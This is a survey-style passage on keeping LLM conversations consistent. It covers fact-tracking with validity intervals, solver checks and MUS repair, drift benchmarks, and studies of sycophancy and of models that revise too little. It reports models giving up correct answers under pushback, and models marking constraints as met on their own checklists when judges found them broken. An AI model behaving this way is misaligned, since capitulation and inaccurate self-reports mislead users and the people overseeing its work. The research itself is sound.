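The extractor ran at temperature 0, which removes the random draw between tokens. A model's output can still vary between runs, as Laban and colleagues found with whole conversations, where small differences can build up. An extractor can also repeat the same mistake. If it always labels opening hours as additive, the exclusive-property detector will always miss a conflict between opening times of ten o'clock and nine o'clock. A better test would run the extractor on several wordings of the same conversation and measure how much the final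 score changes.

The graph makes errors easier to trace, because each alarm comes with the two conflicting claims and the name of the detector. Evaluating 1,000 turns with the graph cost $0.71, compared with $27.10 when GPT-4o read the full history.

### Facts that stop being true

A door can be locked at noon and open at one without contradiction. *FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) handles such changes in story outlines by giving each fact a validity interval, the part of the story during which it holds.

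A language model splits each event into pre-facts, which are valid up to the start of the event, and post-facts, which are valid from its end onwards. Facts that hold throughout the event count as both. Starts and ends are positions in the story, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Event | Position | Pre-fact | Post-fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| a guard locks the door | 0.1–0.2 | the door is unlocked | the door is locked |
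| Mara picks the lock and opens the door | 0.5–0.6 | the door is locked | the door is open |

At first, "the door is locked" is valid from 0.2 onwards, and then "the door is open" becomes valid at 0.6. The two conflict, but both are post-facts, so the software treats the later one as an update and shortens the earlier interval to 0.2–0.6. The intervals no longer overlap, so there is no contradiction.

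The software reports a contradiction only between an earlier event's post-fact and a later event's pre-fact. Suppose someone breaks down the locked door at 0.8. That event requires a locked door, but the story has left the door open. If the pre-fact is valid from $l_1$ to $r_1$ and the post-fact from $l_2$ to $r_2$, the condition for reporting a contradiction is

$$l_1 \le l_2 \le r_1 \le r_2$$

Here the pre-fact "the door is locked" runs from 0.5 to 0.8. Mara's event had already required a locked door at 0.5. The post-fact "the door is open" runs from 0.6 onwards. Since $0.5 \le 0.6 \le 0.8 \le \infty$, the software reports a contradiction.

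The same idea could work in the museum chat, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test it on conversations. A statement in turn 38 that the museum is open on Mondays conflicts with the closing day from turn 4 if the language model treats it as something that was already true. If the statement is instead that the museum has just started opening on Mondays, the new hours are only a post-fact, so the software records an update. The result therefore depends on whether the language model correctly detects a change.

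A missed update can also cause a false alarm later. A classifier gives each pair of facts a contradiction score between 0 and 1. The software updates an old fact only if the score is above 0.8, but it reports a contradiction at any score above 0.2359. Suppose "the door is locked" and "the door is ajar" score 0.5. When someone leaves the door ajar, the software still records it as locked because the score is too low for an update. If a later event requires the door to be ajar, the software reports a contradiction, even though the story is consistent.

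Lyu and colleagues tested FactTrack on 90 story outlines of 39 events each. GPT-4 rated the reported pairs of events from 1 to 5. The 300 strongest reports from FactTrack running on GPT-4 averaged 2.60, versus 2.36 for pairs that GPT-4 found by reading the whole outline and 1.42 for random pairs. The rating prompt asked for a single score covering both contradictions and repetition, so repeated events could also get a high rating.

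FactTrack on GPT-4 flagged 8,883 pairs in total, almost 100 per outline, while the researchers estimated that each outline contained three to five clear contradictions and several dozen partial ones. On a separate collection of documents, FactTrack running on GPT-4o-mini found 62.8% of the contradictions, while asking the same model directly found only 5.6%. However, only 52.7% of FactTrack's reports were correct, compared with 89.3% of those from asking the model directly.

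Removing the tracking of validity intervals lowered the average rating from 2.41 to 2.38 when GPT-4 was given only the two events, and from 2.39 to 2.36 when it was given the whole outline. These small drops don't support Lyu and colleagues' claim that the tracking is critical to performance. Validity intervals are a sensible way to represent change, but most of the method's measured advantage seems to come from breaking events into smaller facts.

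### Claims that never reach the record

All these methods depend on the extractor. If it misses the closing day in turn 4, the check in turn 38 has nothing to compare the museum visit with. The record doesn't show the omission, because it would look the same if nobody had mentioned the closing day.

The losses add up because both sides of a contradiction have to reach the record. Suppose the extractor finds 90% of claims, the search finds the right earlier entry 90% of the time, and the classifier recognises 90% of the conflicts it sees. If the errors are independent, the system catches

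$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 66\%$$

of contradictions between two statements. A conflict among three statements requires another successful extraction and another successful search, which reduces the figure to 53%.

An extractor can also record a claim incorrectly. If the assistant said that the museum is closed on Mondays in winter and the extractor leaves out "in winter", the check will wrongly flag a plan to visit on a Monday in July. The bad entry can affect every later turn that mentions the museum, whereas a classifier's mistake in a simple pairwise check affects one comparison. Lewis and colleagues also warn that early errors can spread through VISTA's later steps.

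Shil and Samui found that most of SKG-Eval's failures came from extraction, especially fragmented claims and names that the software failed to match. Lyu and colleagues call splitting events into facts a bottleneck, partly because the original sentences can be ambiguous. A better contradiction classifier would do little to fix either problem.

Sometimes the software discards a claim that the extractor recorded correctly. SKG-Eval excludes everything from a turn whose overall score is below 0.40, to keep poor answers out of later comparisons. But if a rambling reply includes a promise about nuts, the assistant still made that promise, even if the reply scores poorly. SKG-Eval also caps the score of a contradictory turn at 0.40, so a turn that reaches the cap is kept. The graph would then contain both the old claim and the one that contradicts it, and a later reply could trigger an alarm by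 agreeing with either.

Keeping the original sentence with each entry would make many of these errors easier to correct. When the checker finds a possible conflict, it can reread that sentence and find that the closing day applies only in winter. It can also search the transcript for claims the extractor missed. The VISTA test gives some support for using the stored claims and the dialogue together, since four of the five models clearly did better with both than with either alone.

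### Promises that simply lapse

Silent forgetting is harder to detect because it may not produce a new claim to check. Shil and Samui include it among the six failures that SKG-Eval should detect, but acknowledge that the scores capture it only partly. They suggest that inspecting the graph would reveal the rest.

SKG-Eval's closest measure is a score for how well a reply connects to the earlier conversation. Each new node $u$ gets a value $a(u)$ of 1.0 if a stated fact links it to an older node, 0.65 if only similarity of meaning does, and 0.20 if nothing does. The score averages these values, weighted by the importance $\iota(u)$ of each node:

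$$S = \frac{\sum_u \iota(u)\,a(u)}{\sum_u \iota(u)}$$

If the graph already contains the Monday plan, walnut cake is directly linked to it and gets the maximum value of 1.0, so the reply that breaks the promise looks perfectly connected. A reply that introduces no new nodes also scores 1, even if it is 140 words long and the assistant promised to stay under 100. The measure can detect an abrupt change of subject, but it can miss a forgotten promise when the subject stays the same.

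To catch these lapses, software has to go through the recorded promises for each reply, identify which ones apply, and check whether the reply keeps them. The 100-word limit always applies, so the software counts the words in every reply. The promise about nuts applies whenever the assistant suggests food, so the software checks the ingredients, even if no search would have connected "walnut cake" with "free of nuts".

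The record of the promised reminder about train tickets must also include the deadline, so that the software can run its check on that date even if nobody has written anything.

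## Does a logically consistent record prevent broken commitments?

Suppose the assistant says in turn 6 that a walking tour starts at 2, in turn 11 that it lasts three hours, and in turn 25 that it will be over by 4. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. A three-hour tour that starts at 2 ends at 5, a tour from 2 until 4 lasts two hours, and a three-hour tour that is over by 4 starts by 1. A check that compares claims two at a time will therefore miss the conflict, as it would with the museum visit on the 12th.

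Conflicts can be even harder to find in larger sets of claims. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for any $N \geq 3$, there is a set of $N(N-1)/2$ claims that can't all be true, although every pair of them is consistent. Their construction works like a map-colouring problem. For example, four friends might each be staying at one of a town's three hotels, with six claims, one for each pair of friends, that the two are at different hotels. The six claims can't all be true because there are only three hotels, but any five can be, so even checking five claims at a time would miss the conflict.

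*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) trains a network to score the consistency of a whole set of statements at once. Another approach is to write the claims as formulas and use a solver to test them exactly.

### What a solver does

A satisfiability solver takes a list of formulas and either finds values that make all of them true or proves that no such values exist. In the first case the list is satisfiable, and in the second it is unsatisfiable. Basic solvers handle only variables that are true or false, while others, such as Z3, also handle numbers. If $s$ is the tour's starting time and $d$ is its length in hours, the three claims are

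$$s = 2, \qquad d = 3, \qquad s + d \le 4$$

Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives $5 \le 4$, so the list is unsatisfiable. Given only the first and third, the solver could return $s = 2$ and $d = 1$.

A real record has many other entries, so the software also has to find the ones that conflict. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a group of formulas that cannot all be true together, though the rest can be if any one is removed. The software can find an MUS by leaving out one formula at a time. Suppose the record also says that the tour is in English. The other entries still conflict without that one, so the software discards it. Leaving out any of the other three resolves the conflict, so the software puts each of them back, and those three are the MUS. Solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a conflicting subset that may still contain irrelevant entries.

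To repair the record, the software has to remove at least one entry from every MUS. If the record also says that the tour takes at most two hours, removing "lasts three hours" resolves both conflicts. That is the smallest repair, but the tour may really last three hours, and the formulas don't show which claim is false.

The formulas also need to include ordinary knowledge, for example that nobody can visit a closed museum and that walnuts are nuts. Without it, the solver would find nothing wrong with the plan in turn 38.

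He and colleagues avoid the translation into formulas by asking a language model whether a group of claims is consistent and narrowing the group down step by step. In sets of about 30 claims, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4% of the valid claims when asked to pick out the largest consistent subset in one go, and 96.8% with the narrowing procedure. On a second dataset, the direct request did slightly better, at 98.4% compared with 95.8%. Every conflict planted in the first dataset was between two claims, so its result doesn't show how well a model finds conflicts among three claims.

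### Checking each answer with a solver

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used a solver to keep a model's answers to related questions consistent. Each of their 390 case files has a set of premises, such as the rules for booking rooms, and groups of about five questions. Each question asks whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown.

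The language model translates each of its answers into a formula. "Entailed" adds the statement to the record, "contradicted" adds its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing. After $t$ questions, the record is

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \phi(\mathcal{P}) \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_t$$

Here $\phi(\mathcal{P})$ stands for the premises and $\psi_i$ for the commitment from answer $i$. A solver checks the record after every answer. If the record contradicts itself, the language model receives an unsatisfiable core and proposes a repair. It can change its latest answer, weaken the formula or withdraw earlier commitments, and the software prioritizes repairs that withdraw the fewest commitments. After two failed attempts, the software changes the latest answer to "unknown".

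In the paper's example, a model outputs that two meetings may overlap and later outputs that all overlaps respect the room's capacity, which the premises rule out. The system changes the first answer to "unknown". In a chat, the assistant would also have to correct that answer openly.

| Method (DeepSeek-R1) | Correct answers | Groups of answers without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| each question answered alone | 80% | 56% |
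| majority vote over 20 samples per question | 86% | 63% |
| solver check | 82% | 88% |
| solver check and repair | 85% | 94% |

Majority voting gave the most correct answers, but more than a third of its groups of answers still contained a contradiction. Improving answers individually therefore did little to make them consistent with each other.

The model answered each question without seeing its earlier answers, so the 56% isn't a contradiction rate for conversations. Salla and colleagues describe a baseline that does see earlier answers, but don't report results for it. The consistency score also measures almost exactly what the method enforces. Since "unknown" adds no commitment, a model that answered "unknown" to everything would score 100%.

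They report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, which would rule out this shortcut, but their numbers are hard to reconcile. In a second set of runs with DeepSeek-R1, the solver check without repair raised the share of consistent groups from 62% to 92%. This version makes a group consistent by changing an answer to "unknown", so 30 more consistent groups in every 100 should take at least 30 such changes, or about 6% of all answers. But the share of "unknown" answers rose by only one percentage point.

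Showing the model the unsatisfiable core made a modest difference. Averaged over five models, the check alone raised the share of consistent groups from 52% to 84%. Retrying without the core raised it to 88%, and retrying with the core raised it to 91%.

### When the record is consistent and the answer breaks it

Salla and colleagues add every answer to the record, so an answer that conflicts with an earlier one makes the record unsatisfiable. An assistant that writes a travel plan might keep the plan separate from the record. In turn 38 of the museum chat, a record with the closing day and the promise about nuts stays satisfiable whatever the plan contains. The solver finds a conflict with the plan only if the software adds the plan to the record and checks again.

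*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) introduces a benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH, to separate these two kinds of failure. Its 816 test problems are logic puzzles, schedules and seating plans. Each conversation has 4 to 10 turns, and each turn adds one to three constraints, such as "Karen sits in seat 3". After each turn, the model has to return a complete solution that meets every constraint so far. By the last turn, it has to meet 11 to 13 constraints on average.

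Let $L_t$ be the record after turn $t$ and $\Phi(A_t)$ the model's answer written as formulas. Kawada calls a failure a contradiction if $L_t$ itself is unsatisfiable, and satisfiable drift if $L_t$ is satisfiable but the answer conflicts with it, making $L_t \cup \Phi(A_t)$ unsatisfiable. Satisfiable drift is also a cross-turn contradiction if the broken constraint comes from an earlier turn. In one seating problem, for example, Qwen3-8B put Karen in seat 3 in turn 1, as required, but moved her to seat 4 in turn 4.

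Kawada compared four methods on four open-weight models. With the direct method, the model just answers. With chain of thought, it first writes up to three short lines of reasoning. With the record-only method, it also receives a record of the constraints that a language model has extracted from the conversation so far. The last method, MUS-Repair, adds a solver that checks both the record and the answer. If either check fails, the model gets up to two more attempts, along with a message about the problem. The table shows the percentage of turns with a correct answer.

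| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Record only | MUS-Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 38.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 68.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 |

Showing the record without checking the answers made Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b worse, and both drops were statistically significant. Kawada suggests that the record takes up prompt space that a model needs for reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the record, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 35.6% to 24.0% on logic puzzles but rose from 41.1% to 56.9% on schedules, although both kinds of problem have about the same number of constraints.

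MUS-Repair did best with every model. Satisfiable drift accounted for 98.1% of the remaining errors with Qwen3-32B and at least 99.9% with the other three models. Kawada concludes that after repair, models rarely contradict themselves but still forget earlier commitments.

### How much of this follows from the design?

The benchmark makes impossible records rare because Kawada's software, when generating a problem, accepts new constraints only if they can be satisfied together with all the earlier ones. An accurate record of such a conversation is always satisfiable, so a contradiction in Kawada's sense can arise only from a mistake in extracting the constraints. Real users sometimes ask for impossible things, and real assistants sometimes make impossible claims, such as that a three-hour tour starting at 2 will end by 4. We therefore can't infer from the 98% how the two kinds of failure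 would compare in ordinary conversations.

For the same reason, MUS-Repair hardly ever used the step it is named after, which is giving the model an MUS. It does this only when the record is logically inconsistent.

| Model | Alarms: record impossible | Alarms: answer breaks the record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 12,089 |
| Qwen3-32B | 212 | 10,489 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 5,300 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 6,255 |

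These counts include retries. Three of the four models had almost no impossible records to repair, so nearly all of their improvement must have come from the other feedback or from the extra attempts. The other methods got only one attempt (apart from retries for cut-off answers), and Kawada didn't test retries without feedback.

With Qwen3-32B, the only model that often produced impossible records, repair using the MUS left the record satisfiable in only 17.2% of the 87 affected turns. One reason may be that a retry replaces only the constraints extracted in the current turn, so a mistaken entry from an earlier turn stays in the record and can make every later check fail.

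Satisfiable drift also includes errors other than forgetting, since the record contains the latest message's constraints and an answer can break those too. In turn 2 of the seating problem, the user asked that Charlie and Frank not sit next to each other, and Qwen3-8B immediately put them in seats 6 and 7. That happened with the direct method, but the same kind of error would count as drift under MUS-Repair. Kawada doesn't report how many of the broken constraints came from earlier turns.

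The drop in accuracy over a conversation is less informative than it looks for a similar reason. With MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-120b answered correctly 93% of the time in turn 1 and 40% of the time in turn 10. Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%. But an answer has to meet every constraint so far, and there are about ten times as many in turn 10 as in turn 1. Suppose gpt-oss-120b has a 93% chance of meeting the constraints from any one turn, however old they are, and these chances are independent. By turn 10, it would still be fully correct only

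$$0.93^{10} \approx 48\%$$

of the time. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives about 4%, slightly below the measured 6%. The independence assumption is crude, because constraints interact and each new one leaves fewer valid solutions. Still, most of the decline could happen without any forgetting.

Either way, the user gets a seating plan that breaks the rules. Kawada's practical advice also holds, because a system that checks only whether its record is consistent would have missed nearly all of these errors.

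### Finding the error and fixing it

MUS-Repair checked the answers against the record. Over 5,672 turns, the check flagged all 3,970 of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, but the model failed to correct them within two more attempts, and the system returned them anyway.

| Model | Turns in which the answer broke the record | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,131 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,643 | 5.5% |
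| gpt-oss-20b | 2,402 | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,471 | 21.2% |

Detection and repair are therefore separate problems, and a better detector would have helped little here. Some errors were easier to fix. When Qwen3-8B left someone out of its answer, repair produced a correct answer 65.5% of the time, perhaps because adding a missing name is simpler than rearranging a table. With gpt-oss-20b, however, repair fixed 33.3% of each kind of error.

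The feedback may be partly to blame. When an answer broke the record, the message told the model so, but it didn't name the broken constraint. Kawada proposes listing all the constraints that the answer breaks:

$$\mathcal{V}_t = \{\, c \in L_t : \{c\} \cup \Phi(A_t) \text{ is unsatisfiable} \,\}$$

This is easy to compute, because a complete answer gives everyone a seat and the software can test each constraint separately. He didn't try it, but specific reminders worked best in the ADHD persona study, which gives some reason to expect an improvement.

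A test with commercial models is less encouraging. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each and had them write a proposal. Over six turns, the user pushed for changes with messages such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. Every restatement that the output limit didn't cut off was at least 80% accurate.

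The proposals departed from the constraints anyway. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.4 failed to fully respect them in 7.9% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 93.4%. With GPT-5.4 as a stricter judge, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7% across models. Opus rated most of the failures it found as stretching a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. But human raters, who scored 109 of the proposals, found clear violations in 7.7% of those written in a single reply and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

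The models' own checks did not help find these failures. Each final proposal was supposed to include a checklist of the constraints. In 229 cases, a judge decided that a proposal didn't meet a constraint on the model's checklist. The models had marked the constraint as met in 223 of these cases and flagged it in none.

In a further test, after each of the first five turns, a monitoring model listed the constraints that the proposal no longer met. This lowered the failure rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 26.3 percentage points but made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-235B. The samples were small, and the monitor may have listed the wrong constraints. The user also kept asking for additions, which gave the models a competing instruction that DRIFT-BENCH doesn't include.

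Frontier models also fail on constraints that a program can check, according to *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with many constraints. On average, the tested models met 37.5% of the individual constraints on form, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, and only two Gemini models met more than half.

### Knowing the record and obeying it

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested more directly whether a correct record leads to correct behaviour. In the test conversations, the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They measured how many current rules each reply followed and how often a reply still followed a rule the user had withdrawn or replaced, which they call relapse.

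They first asked Llama 3.1 8B to write down the current rules before each reply. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, and the share of current rules it followed fell from 79.3% to 58.7%, so a bad record can do harm. They then supplied a perfect record and also trained the model to keep its own. The table shows results on conversations that include kinds of rules absent from training.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Current rules followed | Relapse |
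|---|---|---|
| no record | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| perfect record of current rules | 87.7% | 14.8% |
| perfect record that also lists old rules as "do not follow" | 87.1% | 38.0% |
| trained to keep its own record | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| also trained to prefer replies that obey the record | 83.4% | 9.4% |

A perfect record helped the model follow current rules but didn't reduce relapse into old ones. Listing the old rules nearly tripled relapse, even though the list included an instruction not to follow them. A record may need to keep replaced entries for checking, but showing them to a small model can increase relapse.

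After the first stage of training, the model wrote a fully correct record in 92% of turns in conversations with familiar kinds of rules, yet it relapsed more often than before. The second stage used pairs of replies to the same message, one that followed a withdrawn rule and one that followed only the current rules. It cut relapse to 9.4%, while the records remained about as accurate. So the model learned to keep the record in the first stage and to obey it in the second. These results come from small models and formatting rules. The training also lowered accuracy on a standard test of single instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%.

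### Having the solver write the answer

Every DRIFT-BENCH problem has a solution, and the software had already written the record in a form that the Z3 solver can read. With an accurate record, Z3 could have produced a valid seating plan without another attempt by the language model.

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for travel planning. A language model turns the traveller's request into code, and a solver uses the code to work out the itinerary. On a benchmark of trips within the United States, the best version met all the constraints for 93.9% of the test requests. OpenAI's o1-preview, a strong model at the time, did so for 10% when it wrote the plans itself.

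If a request is impossible, the unsatisfiable core shows which requirements can't be met together. In one example, there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the system suggested a different destination. The core is much more useful here than in DRIFT-BENCH, because the user can decide which requirement to give up.

The solver guarantees only that the plan meets the constraints in its formulas. If the language model leaves out the promise about nuts, the solver may well choose the walnut cake. A new plan can also change things the traveller was happy with. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) tests a similar system for revising itineraries after a disruption, and its solver does not favour plans close to the old one. If the traveller asks for a different Monday, Tuesday may change as well unless the record lists Tuesday's plan as a constraint. A promise such as staying neutral between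 two hotels also has no obvious formula.

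## When is departing from an earlier statement the right thing to do?

Suppose the assistant was wrong in turn 4 and the museum is open on Mondays after all. A checker that always favours the earlier statement would keep the assistant consistent by removing the museum from the Monday plan in turn 38 and every later turn, so the traveller would miss it. Early statements are also often the least informed. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to attempt an answer before they have enough information and then rely on it too heavily, and a strict checker would prevent them from revising that first attempt.

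### Four reasons to depart from turn 4

The table gives four versions of the museum chat. In each, something happens after turn 4 that could lead the assistant to depart from its earlier statement.

| Reason | What happens | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| new evidence | The traveller pastes a notice from the museum's website with new Monday hours. | "I said it was closed on Mondays, but this notice is newer, so let's go then." |
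| changed request | The traveller writes, "My cousin isn't coming, so nuts are fine." | "Then I'll stop avoiding nuts." |
| the assistant's own error | The assistant rereads a leaflet from turn 2 and finds that the closing day is Tuesday. | "I misread the leaflet earlier. The museum closes on Tuesdays, so Monday works." |
| pressure | The traveller writes, "No, you're wrong. It's open on Mondays." | "The leaflet lists Monday as the closing day. Have you seen other hours somewhere?" |

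An assistant is justified in departing from an earlier statement when it has new evidence, the request has changed, or it discovers an error, as long as it acknowledges the change. The traveller can then rearrange anything that depended on the old claim, and the software can mark the entry as replaced, much as a retraction removes a proposition from Hamblin's commitment store.

Under pressure alone, the assistant should keep its claim, because the traveller has given no reason to think it false. If it gives in, it will probably write something like "You're right, I apologise, the museum is open on Mondays." A real correction acknowledges the change just as openly, so software can't tell the two apart by looking for an apology. Checking the user's wording can fail too. SKG-Eval's revision filter, which looks for words like "change", would exempt the reply to "Change that, it's open on Mondays",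 which also gives no reason.

An assistant can also give in by slowly changing its stance to agree with the user, which University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* calls "opinion adaptation". In its example, a chatbot praises self-driving cars, then plays down or abandons its arguments after the user expresses distrust. If each reply differs only slightly from the last, a checker has to compare new replies with the original statement to notice the change.

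### How easily do models give up correct answers?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A University of Arizona team tested seven models in long conversations and published the results in *Scientific Reports* (summarised by the university in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, 2026). In one test, where the conversation contained repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics.

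In another test, the prompts became increasingly argumentative. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret those answers. Its score may reflect its tone more than how readily it changes its position.

Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, corrected their errors 100% of the time when they got a second chance. A model that changed its answer whenever anyone questioned it could do equally well, so to interpret this result, we would also need to know how often the four models abandoned correct answers when given the same chance.

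Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, which the researchers call "reverberation". Neither the first nor the latest answer is a safe choice in such a conversation, because the answer depends on where the model is in the cycle. The university quotes the senior author, Marvin Slepian, as saying that these problems have persisted over the study's three years. However, the newest of the seven models came out in January 2025, so the study can't show whether the problems persist in models from 2026.

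UNESCO commissioned a larger test from University College London (UCL). The report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, came out on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate summit in Turkey. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, models answered about 90% of straightforward climate questions correctly. In a separate experiment with 15 models, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disputed the correct answers. All 15 models gave up some correct answers, but the headline doesn't mean that they gave up every one.

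News outlets interpret the report's most striking figure, "eight times out of 10", differently. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* takes it to mean that models abandoned correct facts 80% of the time when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK takes it to mean that 80% of switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. Only the second reading fits the other numbers. Accuracy started at about 90%, so if models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers, it would have fallen by about 72 points. It fell by 31 to 35 points, which means that models abandoned 34% to 39% of their correct answers, including roughly 28% to 31% at the first mild objection.

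Some of the later objections gave the model a reason to change its answer. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026), the science communicator Sam Illingworth lists the three kinds of pressure used in the experiment: plain disagreement, a false claim of expertise, and made-up evidence. A model that changes its answer because of made-up evidence has been deceived, which is a different failure from giving in without a reason. But if most switches came at the first mild objection, most were probably cases of giving in.

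Illingworth also points out that the report gives no results by model for this experiment and names only two of the 15. He ran his own small test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with nine conversations each. None of them changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini opened every reply by saying the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying the claim was false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after he claimed to be a climate scientist. Twenty-seven conversations are too few to contradict the UNESCO report, but they suggest the problem varies between products.

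ChatGPT's behaviour in those five conversations would also be hard for a checker to detect because, as with a lapsed promise, there is no new claim to compare with the old one.

Training may explain part of this. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The warmer versions made significantly more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that how a user phrases a message also affects how sycophantic the reply is.

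### When models don't revise enough

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite problem. The benchmark covers abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation for some evidence, as a doctor or detective does. Part of it examines whether models notice contradictions in their own written reasoning.

One language model splits the reasoning into steps, and a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, then gives each step two scores. A step counts as an unresolved contradiction if a later step conflicts with it and the model that wrote the reasoning never acknowledges the conflict. A step counts as backtracking if, in that step, the model recognises an error in its earlier reasoning and changes direction. The judge's instructions describe these as the same event, differing only in whether the model noticed the conflict.

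If step 1 of a plan says that the museum is closed on Mondays and step 4 sends the traveller there on a Monday, step 1 is marked as an unresolved contradiction. If step 4 instead begins "Wait, I misread the leaflet, it closes on Tuesdays", step 4 counts as backtracking and step 1 isn't marked. Considering the museum and rejecting it counts as neither. A single contradiction score would not distinguish the unacknowledged conflict from the explicit correction.

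Across eight models, unresolved contradictions were more common in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the difference appeared from the first steps. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign of an eventual error. But it couldn't serve as an early warning, because the judge marks step 1 only after reading the later step that conflicts with it. Reasoning that led to a wrong answer also tended to be longer, which gives each early step more chances to be contradicted.

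Backtracking was also more common around the middle of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Harder questions probably cause both more corrections and more errors, so this doesn't mean that backtracking is harmful. GPT-5.6-Luna backtracked in only 1 of 684 reasoning traces. Its published traces are short, so it may have made corrections that it didn't write down.

These scores are for single pieces of reasoning, not conversations. Salimi and colleagues looked at random samples of the judge's output but didn't measure its accuracy systematically. The judge's instructions also treat the earlier claim as the wrong one, but in an unresolved contradiction the later claim could just as well be wrong.

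Another of their tests is closer to a conversation. In each of 50 cases, a model had to name the group behind a set of cyberattacks. It received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and gave an answer after each turn, with all its earlier answers still in view. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, it named the same group every time. Only 7 runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and 2 went from correct to wrong.

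The published accuracies imply that 326 runs began with a wrong answer, so new evidence led to a correction in about 2% of them. Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. That may be true, but they didn't test whether the models could name the right group when given all the evidence at once. A model that doesn't know the group has no correct answer to switch to. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning or reduced it to a minimum.

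Changing answers more often wasn't enough to improve results. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its runs but never found the right group.

The climate and cyberattack tests used different tasks and mostly different conditions, so their numbers aren't comparable. Still, the two failures could occur in the same model. In the climate test, a person told the model it was wrong without giving a reason. In the cyberattack test, the model received evidence but nobody told it it was wrong.

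### Should a checker favour the old claim or the new one?

The best argument for keeping an earlier answer is that most of a good model's first answers are correct, so a challenge can spoil more answers than it can fix. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, for example, researchers asked four models 237 exam questions and challenged the answers three times. All four models changed about a third of their answers after the first challenge. The first column below is calculated from the published counts in the other three columns.

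| Model | Correct at first | Changed from correct to wrong | Changed from wrong to correct | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 205 | 43 | 10 | 172 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 192 | 38 | 17 | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 41 | 18 | 143 |
| Sider Fusion | 142 | 27 | 25 | 140 |

Every model would have done better by keeping its first answers, even though each was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a correct one to a wrong one. Gemini corrected 31% of its wrong answers and changed 21% of its correct ones to wrong ones, but it lost more correct answers than it gained because it started with more than six times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

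If $a$ is the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ the chance that a challenge spoils a correct answer, and $w$ the chance that it fixes a wrong one, then allowing changes improves accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,w > a\,r, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad a < \frac{w}{w+r}$$

For these four models, the break-even point lies between 51% and 66%, and each model's first answers were more accurate than that. Keeping to the earlier answer also has a practical benefit, since the traveller may already have booked something based on turn 4.

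The argument for correction is that $w$ and $r$ depend on what the model learns between the two answers. A notice from the museum's website makes a right change much more likely and a wrong one much less likely, while a third "you're wrong" does neither. Later replies can also draw on more information than earlier ones. A checker that always kept the first claim would treat every correction as an error, so a mistake in turn 4 could spread through 34 turns of plans.

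A test of stability alone would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests persuasion towards both wrong and correct answers. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o got only 27.3% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

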